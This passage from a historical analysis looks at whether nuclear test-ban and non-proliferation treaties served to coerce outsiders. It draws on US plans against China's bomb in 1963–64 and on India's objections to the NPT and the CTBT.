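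The first Soviet draft of the treaty would have taken effect only after France ratified it, William Waldegrave, a British Foreign Office minister, wrote in the United Nations' *Disarmament* (1989). The American and British negotiators refused this condition because de Gaulle could then have blocked the treaty by not ratifying it. The draft did not require China's ratification.

We therefore can't tell how a treaty's members will treat a state just from knowing that it hasn't joined. France's alliance with the United States mattered more than its refusal to sign. But an alliance did not guarantee good treatment, since the Soviet Union had cut off nuclear help to its ally China. The treaty left its members free to reward one outsider and pressure another for the same refusal. China could reasonably call that a double standard, but it came mostly from American policy, and the treaty did not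 require it.

### What the non-aligned states wanted

More than 100 states eventually signed the treaty. Many of their reasons appear in the UN General Assembly's *Urgent need for suspension of nuclear and thermo-nuclear tests*, the record of a debate on 23 October 1963 in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Senegal's delegate, Kane, objected that the treaty allowed underground tests, did not restrict the production of nuclear weapons or reduce stockpiles, and did not end the threat of war. China could have made the same criticisms. Kane supported the treaty anyway, saying that a partial agreement was better than none and that this one saved the world from fallout.

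Fallout was the original reason for wanting a ban. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with about twice the expected force and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive debris. One crew member later died. A month after the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, became the first statesman to propose a separate ban on testing, which he called a "standstill agreement". Burr and Montford cite an American government study that tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone. States without nuclear weapons bore some of this risk and got nothing from the tests, so the ban removed a real harm to them.

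The non-aligned states also wanted to end underground tests. Iraq had been among the first to sign, but its delegate, Pachachi, warned that continued underground testing would largely cancel the treaty's gains. He thought it would stimulate the arms race, revive the danger that more states would get the bomb, and perhaps lead parties to withdraw from the treaty and resume the tests it banned. Brazil's delegate, Bernardes, proposed as a compromise that the nuclear powers immediately ban underground tests above a size that existing national equipment could detect, while they went on arguing about inspections. He said one side thought two or three inspections a year were enough and the other insisted on at least seven, but he considered the disagreement solvable.

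Indonesia's delegate, Palar, was more suspicious. He said the three nuclear powers had avoided taking a position on underground tests, which suggested to him that they did not want an agreement at the moment. He also guessed that Washington would give France nuclear help only if it joined the treaty, and pointed out that France could then test the American information underground. Bringing France in this way might have set back the treaty's aim of slowing the spread of nuclear weapons.

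Mali's delegate said that the money spent on the arms race would be better spent on developing countries. On 4 November, in the debate recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), Nigeria's delegate called for a ban on the use of nuclear weapons, similar to the pledge China suggested a year later.

Bernardes came closest to China's complaint about who decides. The three original parties sat on the Eighteen-Nation Committee, the Geneva disarmament body that also had eight non-aligned members, but they had written the treaty outside it. He warned them against seeming to set up "a kind of nuclear directorate" whose decisions everyone else would merely ratify. Jordan's delegate replied in November that it mattered whether an agreement served the whole world, not where the powers had reached it.

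Many of the signatories therefore accepted much of China's criticism. Pakistan did so most openly, by signing and publishing its reservations. These signatories differed from China mainly in that they expected a first step to make the next one easier, while China expected it to let the nuclear powers stop there.

### Does joining show that a state gained?

Time's *Apres Moi?* quotes de Gaulle as saying that many states had agreed to the test ban because they lacked the means to test, and that asking them not to was like asking someone not to swim across the Channel. He was right about most signatories. The treaty placed little burden on them, so their consent is weak evidence of whether that burden was fair.

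The remark does not apply to the states that could have built a bomb. West Germany signed after the US secretary of state reassured it. India also signed. The non-aligned states disliked the treaty's exemption for underground tests, but it allowed India, which was one of them, to explode a nuclear device lawfully in 1974.

Some governments signed for reasons that had little to do with testing. According to Time, Israel, which was working on a bomb, wanted to look as peace-loving as Egypt, and East Germany wanted other countries to treat it as a sovereign state. Time also reported in August 1963 that Nepal, Ceylon, Cambodia and Indonesia were slow to approve the treaty because they were wary of angering China.

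The fact that a state signed the treaty also does not show that it gained from it. A government deciding whether to sign compares joining with staying out of a treaty that already exists, but whether it gained depends on a comparison with a world without the treaty. A state can prefer joining to being left outside and still be worse off than if nobody had made the treaty. Clean air benefited signatories and outsiders alike, so it explains why governments wanted the nuclear powers to stop testing, but not why each government signed.

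These governments' requests before 1963 are better evidence. Nehru made his proposal in 1954, and the Asian-African Conference at Bandung appealed for a halt to tests in April 1955. No treaty existed then, so fear of being excluded from one cannot explain these appeals. Several delegates also said that pressure from non-nuclear states had helped produce the ban. So most non-aligned signatories probably did gain from it, compared with a world in which atmospheric tests continued. But they had asked for an end to all tests, and they could have gained from the treaty even if most of its advantages went to other states.

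### The amendment conference of 1991

The non-aligned states never got the underground test ban they expected to follow the partial ban. In August 1988 five parties formally proposed amending the partial ban to make it a full one. Article II requires the three original parties to call a conference if a third of the parties ask for one, but each of the three can still veto any amendment.

Before the conference met, Waldegrave said that Britain would do its duty and help to convene it, but saw no value in it: "It cannot succeed." Britain held a veto, so it was also deciding that the conference would fail. Waldegrave argued that the West still depended on nuclear deterrence, that new missiles and aircraft needed new warheads, and that nobody would trust an untested design. He added that tests had made warheads less likely to explode by accident. Britain kept a full ban as a long-term goal, but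 wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to approach it step by step in their own talks. In 1959 Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had urged President Eisenhower to accept a ban on all tests, including underground ones.

Waldegrave also acknowledged that the 1963 treaty had very little effect on its nuclear members' ability to develop new warheads. France and China had said so at the time, and Iraq had feared it.

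The conference ended in deadlock. The veto left the other parties with no way to insist on going beyond the partial ban. They could leave the treaty, but that would only have restored their right to test in the open air, and most of them had no nuclear weapons to test. The veto does not prove that the original parties had planned in 1963 to stop at a partial ban, and Macmillan's efforts suggest that at least one of them had wanted more.

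## Did the United States try to use the test ban against China?

When China accused the United States and the Soviet Union of colluding against it in 1963, it had to guess what American officials were planning. Historians can now read many of those officials' papers. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used newly declassified documents to show that Kennedy hoped a test ban would help stop the Chinese bomb, asked Moscow to act with him against it, and encouraged officials to look for ways the United States could attack China's nuclear programme on its own. This was much more than McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, had acknowledged in 1988, when he wrote that the White House discussions of such an attack were "talk, not serious planning or real intent".

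### Kennedy's purpose

Kennedy was worried about a Chinese bomb well before the test ban existed. He raised the subject with Khrushchev at their Vienna summit in June 1961, and Khrushchev showed no interest. On 10 January 1963 Bundy told John McCone, the director of the CIA, that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and that the United States should be prepared to act unless China agreed to stop.

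Kennedy linked this aim to the test ban on 22 January, in a talk to the National Security Council and other officials. Two accounts of the talk survive. In the one that Burr and Richelson quote, he said that the "primary purpose" of the treaty talks was to halt or delay China's development of an atomic capability, and that the Russians were as interested as he was in using an agreement as "pressure". According to the State Department's milder *Notes on Remarks of President Kennedy, January 22* (1963), he thought that a test ban "might produce pressure" against a Chinese bomb and could have other helpful consequences that nobody could yet define. In both accounts, he called China a major antagonist of the late 1960s and beyond. He did not explain what kind of pressure he meant, which could have been anything from bad publicity to bombing.

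Averell Harriman was more explicit in a letter to Kennedy the next day. He proposed an understanding with Moscow that neither Germany nor China should have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union feared a nuclear Germany, the United States feared a nuclear China, and treaties against testing and proliferation could restrain both. With such an agreement, Harriman wrote, the two powers could together "compel China to stop nuclear development", if necessary by "threatening to take out the facilities".

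Harriman's proposal was close to what China alleged six months later. China complained of threats against states without nuclear weapons, and Harriman was proposing a threat to keep one of those states from getting them. His letter was advice rather than policy, but Kennedy later chose him to negotiate the treaty and told him to raise the subject in Moscow.

### The Joint Chiefs' study

In February Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, how the United States might use "persuasion, pressure, or coercion" to make China sign a test ban. Their report of 29 April covered measures ranging from diplomacy, propaganda, and inducements such as trade and food aid to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a selected Chinese target. The measures in between included sabotage or invasion by Taiwan's forces, a naval blockade, a South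 Korean invasion of North Korea to put pressure on China's border, and conventional air attacks on nuclear facilities.

Threatening to bomb China's reactors unless it signed the treaty would be coercion on any definition. But China's complaint was that the treaty would make threats more effective, whereas Nitze asked whether the United States could use threats to make the treaty more effective, with China's signature as the demand.

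A treaty can therefore give its members a new reason to threaten outsiders. There are signs that the test ban did this. Dean Rusk told Japan's foreign minister in December 1962 that a Chinese test would "destroy" a test ban, and Kennedy told the British prime minister in June 1963 that the United States would have to resume testing once China tested. If they meant it, stopping China had become a condition of keeping the treaty. But Kennedy had wanted to stop the Chinese bomb since at least 1961, so the treaty could at most have strengthened a motive he already had. The United States also stayed in the treaty when China did test.

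General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs, summed up their advice in a covering memorandum. He considered it "unrealistic to use overt military force", because China might sign under pressure and then break its word. An American blockade or attack would also carry a strong risk of retaliation and escalation, and would be hard to justify to the rest of the world.

LeMay thought Soviet cooperation might change this. If the United States bombed China's nuclear facilities, he wrote, Soviet help could "well be the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence". The chiefs doubted Moscow would give it. The National Security Archive (2001), a research institute that collects declassified documents, says the chiefs also misjudged the Sino-Soviet split because they believed Moscow could influence Beijing better than Washington could.

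### Harriman in Moscow

Bundy had already suggested to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, over lunch on 17 May that their governments discuss China's bomb privately and seriously. Dobrynin instead complained about NATO's planned multilateral nuclear force, which he said made it no easier for Moscow to deal with Chinese nuclear ambitions.

Some officials concluded that the United States could get Soviet help in exchange for dropping the multilateral force. Arthur Barber, an assistant to Nitze, wrote a paper called "Aborting the CHICOM Nuclear Capability" ("CHICOM" was official shorthand for Chinese Communist). It described measures that began with Soviet persuasion and ended with joint American and Soviet air strikes. A few weeks before the Moscow talks, Kennedy himself raised the possibility of giving up the force as part of an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Rusk objected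 that the allies were too deeply involved in the plan, and Kennedy did not press the point.

William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a White House meeting on 21 June that if the two powers could get together, China could be handled even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities". Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded the remark in his diary. According to Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, the official published version of the entry omitted it, and the government declassified it only later. In August 1964, Foster told an interviewer that Kennedy used to wonder aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy China's few facilities. This account relies on Foster's memory, but Kennedy's written instructions support it.

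Many of the officials preparing for the Moscow talks expected little of the partial test ban. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* describes a meeting on 13 June at which the Defense Department preferred an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, backed by "inducements and sanctions". Others at the meeting believed that a partial ban would have no real effect on the spread of weapons, although limiting that spread was its main objective. The Defense Department would therefore have chosen a different treaty to use against China.

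On 15 July Kennedy cabled Harriman in Moscow and asked him to stress to Khrushchev that even a small Chinese nuclear force "could be very dangerous to us all". Harriman was also to find out whether Khrushchev would act to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or would "accept U.S. action aimed in this direction". Kennedy did not specify what action, but after six months of discussion about air strikes, Harriman is very unlikely to have thought that force was excluded.

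Khrushchev would not discuss using the test ban against China. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that when he brought up China at their first meeting, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. Harriman later asked what would happen when China exploded a bomb. Khrushchev answered that the balance of forces would not change, because exploding a bomb was different from producing weapons, and so far only the United States and the Soviet Union had accumulated them.

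Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, then sided with Khrushchev in his quarrel with Mao about nuclear war. Khrushchev joked that Harriman wanted to get him expelled from the party, because people could say that a capitalist supported his views. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, and the joke suggests that Khrushchev refused partly because other Communists would have found it hard to forgive him for plotting with Washington against a socialist state.

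By late July, Khrushchev was telling Harriman that a bomb would make China "more restrained", because those who lacked nuclear weapons shouted loudest. He also said he could not agree to isolate China while France was holding out against the treaty. According to Hughes, Khrushchev suggested that the United States could moderate Chinese behaviour by leaving Taiwan, recognising the government in Beijing and admitting it to the United Nations before it had the bomb.

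The Soviets had a different use for the treaty against China. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman wrote on 18 July that he had pressed the subject of China whenever possible, "without anything to show for it". However, Yuri Zhukov, foreign editor of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, had told him that "all 130 countries" should be induced to join the treaty, and that underdeveloped countries, particularly in Africa, would then put intense pressure on China. Harriman inferred that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China in this way, but he called the theory "too nebulous" to act on.

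This pressure did depend on the treaty, but it did not stop China from getting the bomb. It also fell far short of what Kennedy wanted, which was for Moscow to help stop the programme or at least promise not to object if the United States stopped it.

### Plans for an attack

On 31 July, the day China called the treaty a fraud, William Bundy of the Defense Department (McGeorge's brother) secretly asked the Joint Chiefs to plan conventional strikes that would cause the "severest impact and delay to the Chinese nuclear program". According to the State Department, Kennedy met the National Security Council that afternoon to discuss "Chinese Communist Intentions". Burr and Richelson think he may have told defence officials to look into military action, but they cite no document showing that he did. The next day, Kennedy told reporters that he would like "to take some steps now" to lessen the prospect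 of a nuclear China.

On 15 August an American spokesman denied that there was any collusion against China. This was true in the narrow sense that the United States and the Soviet Union had no joint plan, because Khrushchev had refused to discuss one.

The United States turned to Taiwan instead. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader and the head of its security services, visited Washington in September and asked for American transport and technical help for commando raids on China's nuclear plants. McGeorge Bundy told him that the United States was very interested in anything that could delay the Chinese programme, but that such measures needed careful study. Kennedy asked Chiang whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men to a site as far away as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. Chiang replied that CIA officials had said the day before that the operation was feasible.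 Kennedy wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba, which he said had been based more on hope than on a realistic appraisal. McCone and Chiang agreed to set up a joint planning group, but details of its work are not available.

On 18 November General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent his colleagues a paper headed "Unconventional Warfare Program BRAVO" on how to prevent or delay China's nuclear development. Kennedy was assassinated four days later. In mid-December the chiefs finished the bombing plan that William Bundy had requested. It required many sorties, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same targets. Nobody appears to have taken up that proposal.

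This seems to have been more than talk, since Kennedy wanted the option of an attack and senior officials worked on it for months. Whether he would have ordered one is unknown, and his questions to Chiang show doubts. China had inferred from general beliefs about imperialism that the United States would use its advantage. These documents are much better evidence for that premise than anything China had.

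The evidence does not support the premise that the treaty added to American power. The test ban has no enforcement clause, so it gave its parties no legal right to attack or even inspect a state that had not joined. Foster recalled that Kennedy was willing to consider dangerous moves to make China comply with the treaty, but China had not joined and so had no obligations under it. The United States already had bombers, reconnaissance planes and a partnership with Taiwan. LeMay judged that the missing element was Soviet cooperation. The treaty talks gave Harriman a chance to ask for it, but they did not make Khrushchev any more willing to give it.

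Officials also kept these plans secret, and a threat can't coerce a country that doesn't know about it. The closest thing to a public threat came from Stewart Alsop, a columnist with access to Kennedy and his advisers. He wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that autumn that the president's inner circle had agreed in principle to keep China from becoming a nuclear power "by whatever means". One of his two columns was called "The Real Meaning of the Test Ban". A reader in Beijing could reasonably have taken the columns as a warning, although they came from a journalist and included no demand that China could have met.

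### Robert Johnson's studies

Kennedy and his advisers began looking for ways to stop the Chinese bomb before anyone had worked out how dangerous it would be. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's policy planning staff, completed a study of the question in 1963 and circulated a shorter version in October. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia for the indefinite future. Because American forces could strike China while it had no means of striking the United States, its leaders were very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland was under serious attack. The State Department's intelligence bureau, in a report prepared to help him, predicted that a nuclear China would avoid "nuclear blackmail", which China was accusing the United States of practicing.

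Robert Johnson still expected political trouble, because a bomb might persuade China's neighbours to accommodate it. But he thought the United States could counter this by reassuring its friends and keeping strong conventional forces in the region. Robert Komer, of the National Security Council staff, told McGeorge Bundy that if the study was right, there was less incentive to attack. Bundy still favoured looking into an attack.

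In April 1964 Robert Johnson finished a top secret study of the possible attacks themselves. Burr and Richelson could not see the full text, which was still classified, but they reconstructed its argument from its published conclusions, his own later summary and a colleague's critique. He considered four methods:

- an open, non-nuclear American air attack, which would take too many sorties to destroy the targets completely
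- an air attack by Taiwan, which lacked the capability and could not have hidden American help
- a covert ground attack by agents inside China, where the United States had no suitable agents
- an airdrop of saboteurs from Taiwan, in which a team of 100 could do great damage but not destroy a facility completely

A successful attack would have removed India's immediate reason for building a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But Robert Johnson thought it would delay China by only about four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt its plants underground with stronger air defences. American intelligence might not have found all the targets. China might hit back at Taiwan or at American bases in East Asia. Critics at home and abroad would say that the United States could not accept China as a major power, and some would call it racist for singling China out.

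He then asked when the rest of the world might accept an attack. One case was open Chinese aggression, such as sending troops into the fighting in Laos or Vietnam. He argued that the world might also accept an attack if worldwide treaties banned the spread of nuclear weapons and required an inspected halt to the production of nuclear materials, and China openly violated them.

In making that argument, an American planner was describing how a treaty could make it easier for its members to use force against an outsider, which is an important concession to the objection. China would have broken no legal duty by ignoring treaties it had not joined, so the treaties would not have made an attack lawful. But they might have made other governments more willing to tolerate one, and fear of world opinion was among the main things holding the United States back.

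But Robert Johnson did not think this would work against China. By the time anyone had negotiated such treaties, China would probably have tested a weapon and would then count as an existing nuclear power, like France. France was unlikely to support the agreements, and without France the Soviet Union would not support action that singled out China. Johnson's examples were treaties that did not yet exist. He did not offer the test ban as sufficient grounds for an attack, although it had been in force for six months and China was preparing to do what it forbade.

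It is unclear whether Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's successor, ever saw the study. At the end of April, Rusk sent him a short summary of Robert Johnson's thinking, which advised against military action except possibly as part of a general response to major Chinese aggression.

### The decisions of September 1964

By late summer, satellite photographs showed that China's test site at Lop Nur, in the far west, was nearly ready. On 4 September William Bundy, who had moved to the State Department, proposed that a speech by Rusk hint at preventive action against China's nuclear facilities, which would have turned the secret plans into a public threat. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China prepare, stir up fears of war, and give Beijing a justification for its bomb. On 29 September a State Department spokesman told reporters that a Chinese test might be near, but played down its immediate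 significance.

The main decision came on 15 September, when Rusk, McCone, McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, met at the State Department. They preferred to let the test happen rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking the facilities only if the United States and China were already fighting. But they also wanted to ask Moscow about issuing a joint warning against tests, or even cooperating in a preventive attack. President Johnson approved these recommendations the same day.

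Rusk seems to have given up on stopping the test. McCone (1964), in *Memorandum for the Record*, wrote that when he pressed for a spy flight over Lop Nur to find out the date, Rusk replied that the date did not matter to him. Rusk said he knew the test was inevitable and knew of no political action he would take if he knew the date.

Other officials had not given up. On 17 September, Henry Rowen of the Defense Department told a planning group that a limited, non-nuclear air attack on China's two key installations would delay its nuclear program by two to five years. He thought the Soviets would approve in private, even if they had to protest in public. Robert Johnson answered that one attack would only cause a delay, and that the United States would find it very difficult to repeat it two or three times. Others worried that the precedent might encourage Egypt to attack Israel's nuclear facilities.

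According to Komer's memorandum on the meeting, Walt Rostow, who ran the policy planning staff, said that a big arms control agreement with the Soviets, such as a ban on all nuclear tests, would create "an optimum atmosphere for US pre-emption". He added later that the reaction to an attack would be considerably less if the two powers could isolate China in this way and get world opinion on their side. He did not expect Khrushchev to go that far for quite a while.

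Robert Johnson had made a similar argument while advising against an attack, but Rostow was suggesting conditions under which one might succeed. Rostow's remark is the clearest evidence in these documents that an American official saw arms control as a possible preparation for force. It supports China's general suspicion of arms control more than it supports the charge against the 1963 treaty, because the partial ban had been in force for almost a year and Rostow still thought the right atmosphere would require a larger agreement.

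McGeorge Bundy approached Moscow at a lunch with Dobrynin on 25 September, offering private and serious talks about the Chinese bomb. Dobrynin indicated that the Soviet government already took the bomb for granted. He said it had no importance against either superpower and only a psychological impact in Asia. He also gently remarked that the Soviet Union still had a treaty with China. We don't know whether Moscow would have honoured that alliance, but American planners had to allow for the possibility, and the test ban had not removed the protection the alliance gave China.

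Khrushchev, meanwhile, had made a nuclear threat of his own. On 15 September, responding to remarks by Mao about Soviet territory in the Far East, he warned that the Soviet Union would defend its borders with every means it had, including "up-to-date weapons of annihilation". Burr and Richelson call this the first Soviet nuclear threat against China. A party to the test ban was threatening an outsider that did not yet have the bomb, much as China had predicted. But the quarrel was about a border, and Khrushchev could have made the same threat without the treaty.

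Burr and Richelson conclude that Dobrynin's answer effectively settled the argument over an attack. President Johnson had other reasons for caution, since he was campaigning as the candidate of peace and wanted to keep the conflict in Vietnam from becoming a war with China.

On 15 October the CIA estimated in a memorandum that China could test at any time and would do so within six to eight months. China exploded its bomb the next day. American aircraft collected debris from the explosion, and analysts found that the bomb had used uranium. They had expected plutonium from Baotou, where they believed China had a reactor. They had thought the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was unfinished, but it had been producing weapons-grade uranium since January. The commando raid on Baotou that Kennedy discussed with Chiang would not have damaged the Lanzhou plant.

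## Did later nuclear treaties answer the objection or confirm it?

Less than four years after China's first nuclear test, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for signature. The 1963 test ban had restricted testing, but the NPT barred most of its members from having nuclear weapons. In 1996 the UN General Assembly approved the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which would ban underground tests as well. By then China had accepted a place among the recognised nuclear powers, and India was making many of the complaints that China had made in 1963. Both treaties are decades old, so there is a record of which states came under pressure and what the treaties contributed to it.

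### The bargain of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify. A state that first tested after that date can join only by giving up its nuclear weapons.

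Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state make them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to acquire them. Article III requires those other parties to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but requires nothing similar of the nuclear-weapon states. It also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear state, including states outside the treaty, unless safeguards cover the material.

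In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of technology. Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. It sets no deadline, and a party can negotiate for decades without disarming.

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice, as the test ban does, but the departing state must also give notice and its reasons to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states now hold all the permanent seats. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, but in May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states can no longer use its renewal to demand faster disarmament.

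The first two premises of the objection therefore fit the NPT much better than they fit the test ban. The NPT lets its strong members keep their nuclear weapons and forbids all other members to acquire them. But Article IV leaves the weaker parties considerable freedom to develop nuclear technology. Carl Robichaud, who directs a philanthropic programme on nuclear weapons, wrote in the magazine Asterisk that a state can lawfully enrich uranium and reprocess plutonium until it is "a screw's turn" from a weapon. It could then give notice of withdrawal under Article X.

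States have long disagreed about whether the nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2000), the United States and Russia had eliminated about 38,000 of the almost 70,000 warheads they held in 1986. Yet seven states friendly to Washington, including Brazil, Egypt and Sweden, complained that the nuclear powers had made no "systematic and progressive efforts" to disarm. The warhead cuts do little to answer the charge of coercion, because a state with a thousand warheads can threaten a state with none about as well as a state with thirty thousand can.

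### India's case against the treaty

In 1965 India and the other non-aligned members of the Geneva disarmament committee proposed five principles for a non-proliferation treaty, and the General Assembly adopted them that November. One was an acceptable balance of duties between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Another was that the treaty should be a step towards disarmament.

India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, judged the American and Soviet draft by these principles in a speech on 28 September 1967, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). The draft expressed hopes for disarmament in its preamble and imposed a prohibition in Article II, and Trivedi said there could be no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other". He recalled that the preamble to the 1963 test ban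 had also promised to seek an end to all tests, and said the world was further from that goal four years later.

The draft had no article on inspection yet. Trivedi wanted one that covered every state, because he thought it unjustified to suspect only "the weak, the unarmed and the unpossessed". He also objected that the draft denied non-nuclear states the right to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful uses such as excavation. The Americans offered to provide such explosions as a service, which Indian diplomats called "atomic apartheid".

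Defenders of the draft treaty said that critics should be realistic, since the nuclear powers would never agree to stop making weapons. Trivedi replied that it was equally unrealistic to expect states facing those weapons to be enthusiastic about the treaty. This is a fair reply to the claim that the bargain was balanced, but a weaker one to the claim that an unbalanced treaty was better than none, because many non-nuclear states had their own reasons to fear a nuclear-armed neighbour.

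Romania made a similar complaint at the same meeting, although it belonged to the Soviet alliance. Its delegate said that without disarmament the treaty would "legalize the division of the world into nuclear and non-nuclear States". Romania signed anyway. Robichaud notes that in the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Romania had secretly extracted plutonium.

Trivedi conceded that the nuclear powers would not accept a disarmament programme in the treaty. He suggested an article affirming their "solemn resolve" to take meaningful disarmament measures, and Article VI of the final text comes fairly close to this. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. India still abstained, and dismissed Article VI as an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it".

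Indian government papers suggest why the concession made so little difference. *NPT@50*, from the New Delhi defence research institute IDSA, reports that M. A. Husain, Trivedi's successor in Geneva, wrote in April 1968 of the decision not to sign as already made. Husain privately doubted that a treaty on the spread of weapons needed to deal with existing arsenals, but he advised India to keep arguing that it did, to justify its refusal. A committee of senior officials recommended voting for improvements to the disarmament clauses and then saying that they did not go far enough. India wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, mainly because of China. Its description of the treaty's inequality was accurate, but no likely amendment would have persuaded it to join.

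### Security assurances

States that gave up the bomb wanted protection from states that kept it. Nuclear powers can promise to help a non-nuclear state that faces a nuclear threat (a positive assurance) or promise not to use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear state (a negative assurance). In April 1967, India sent L. K. Jha to Moscow, Washington and London to ask for guarantees. Trivedi told the Geneva committee that such promises "are not the same thing as security".

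The UN Security Council's *Resolution 255 (1968)* was the nuclear powers' answer. It recognises that a nuclear attack or threat against any non-nuclear state would require the Council to act immediately. It welcomes the intention of "certain States" to provide or support immediate assistance, but only to non-nuclear states that are parties to the NPT. Ten members voted for it on 19 June 1968, while Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained.

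Reserving help for members was an inducement by the test of threats and offers, because it left outsiders with the protection they already had under the UN Charter. India's delegation had instructions to object to the link between protection and membership, but Husain had also advised the delegation not to stress the Chinese threat too much, partly because the nuclear powers might respond by offering more assurances. So at least one senior Indian official did not want the powers to meet India's own demand.

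The larger problem with the resolution is that it relied on the Security Council, where a nuclear power that made a threat could veto the response. The Council returned to the subject on 11 April 1995, a month before the parties extended the NPT. Aita (1995) reported in *Security Council Gives Assurances in Case of Nuclear Attack* that the five nuclear powers sponsored a new resolution, number 984, which passed unanimously. The new resolution listed measures that they "would consider undertaking" if someone threatened or attacked an NPT party with nuclear weapons.

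At the UN Security Council's *3514th meeting* (1995), Ukraine's delegate spoke first and said that his country had joined the NPT after "sometimes heated discussions" about what this would mean for its security. Ukraine had given up the Soviet warheads on its soil, although Moscow had kept control of their launch codes. Russia, a sponsor of resolution 984, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The resolution concerns nuclear aggression, so a conventional invasion did not strictly break it, but Russia also used nuclear warnings to discourage other countries from helping Ukraine. Few cases fit China's old charge so well, since a recognised nuclear power used its arsenal to shield its attack on a treaty party that had none. How much the NPT contributed is harder to establish, because Ukraine might not have been able to make the warheads usable even if it had stayed out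 of the treaty.

### China changes sides

China joined the NPT in 1992 as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, which it could do because it had tested in October 1964. A state with China's complaints but a slower weapons programme would have had to disarm to join.

On 29 July 1996 China carried out its last nuclear test and announced that it would stop testing from the next day. The government's statement, in the IAEA's *Communication of 1 August 1996 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1996), still described Chinese nuclear weapons as a means to "counter nuclear blackmail". China also repeated several of its demands from the 1960s, including the withdrawal of nuclear weapons from foreign soil and a pledge by every nuclear power not to use them first. It said it alone had promised unconditionally not to use or threaten to use them against non-nuclear states.

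In 1963 China complained that the nuclear powers were ending atmospheric tests only after collecting the data they needed. In 1996, after testing for 32 years itself, it accepted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which would stop others from doing the same. The CTBT does meet one of China's early complaints, because it bans all nuclear tests, including underground ones, and so restrains the nuclear powers as well. Even so, China's change of position suggests that it had objected mainly to its own place in the nuclear order. Its earlier criticisms could still be right, and India took up several of them.

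### India and the list of 44 states

The General Assembly voted 158 to 3 in favour of the CTBT on 10 September 1996, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against, and Cuba, Lebanon, Syria, Tanzania and Mauritius abstained. China was the second country to sign, after the United States, on the day the treaty opened for signature.

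The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) comes into force only after 44 states named in an annex have ratified it, including the five nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan and Israel. India had already said that it would not sign. Its government saw the CTBT as another unequal bargain because the treaty contained no timetable for disarmament and left the nuclear powers free to improve their weapons without test explosions. In *Negotiating the CTBT*, Arundhati Ghose, India's chief negotiator, quotes the foreign minister's complaint of October 1995 that the NPT's balance of responsibilities "was never honoured".

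India objected separately to the list. The other states had made India's ratification a condition for the treaty to enter into force, so its refusal would block the treaty for everyone. India argued that this violated its sovereign right to stay out. Under another clause, if the treaty was not in force after three years, the states that had ratified it could meet to decide on measures "consistent with international law" to speed up ratification. Indian officials feared that these might include sanctions.

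The objection is legally weak, since being on a list of required ratifications does not oblige a state to ratify. It is stronger politically, because the rule exposed India to pressure from any government that wanted the treaty in force. However, the rule also gave India a veto over the whole treaty, which is more power than an outsider usually has, and the pressure did not work.

The treaty is still not in force 30 years later. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 179 states had ratified it by 2026, but nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. India and three recognised nuclear powers are therefore all holding up the treaty. Late in 2025 the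 United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. States have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, so a norm against testing has held fairly well without a binding treaty.

### India's sanctions and its exemption

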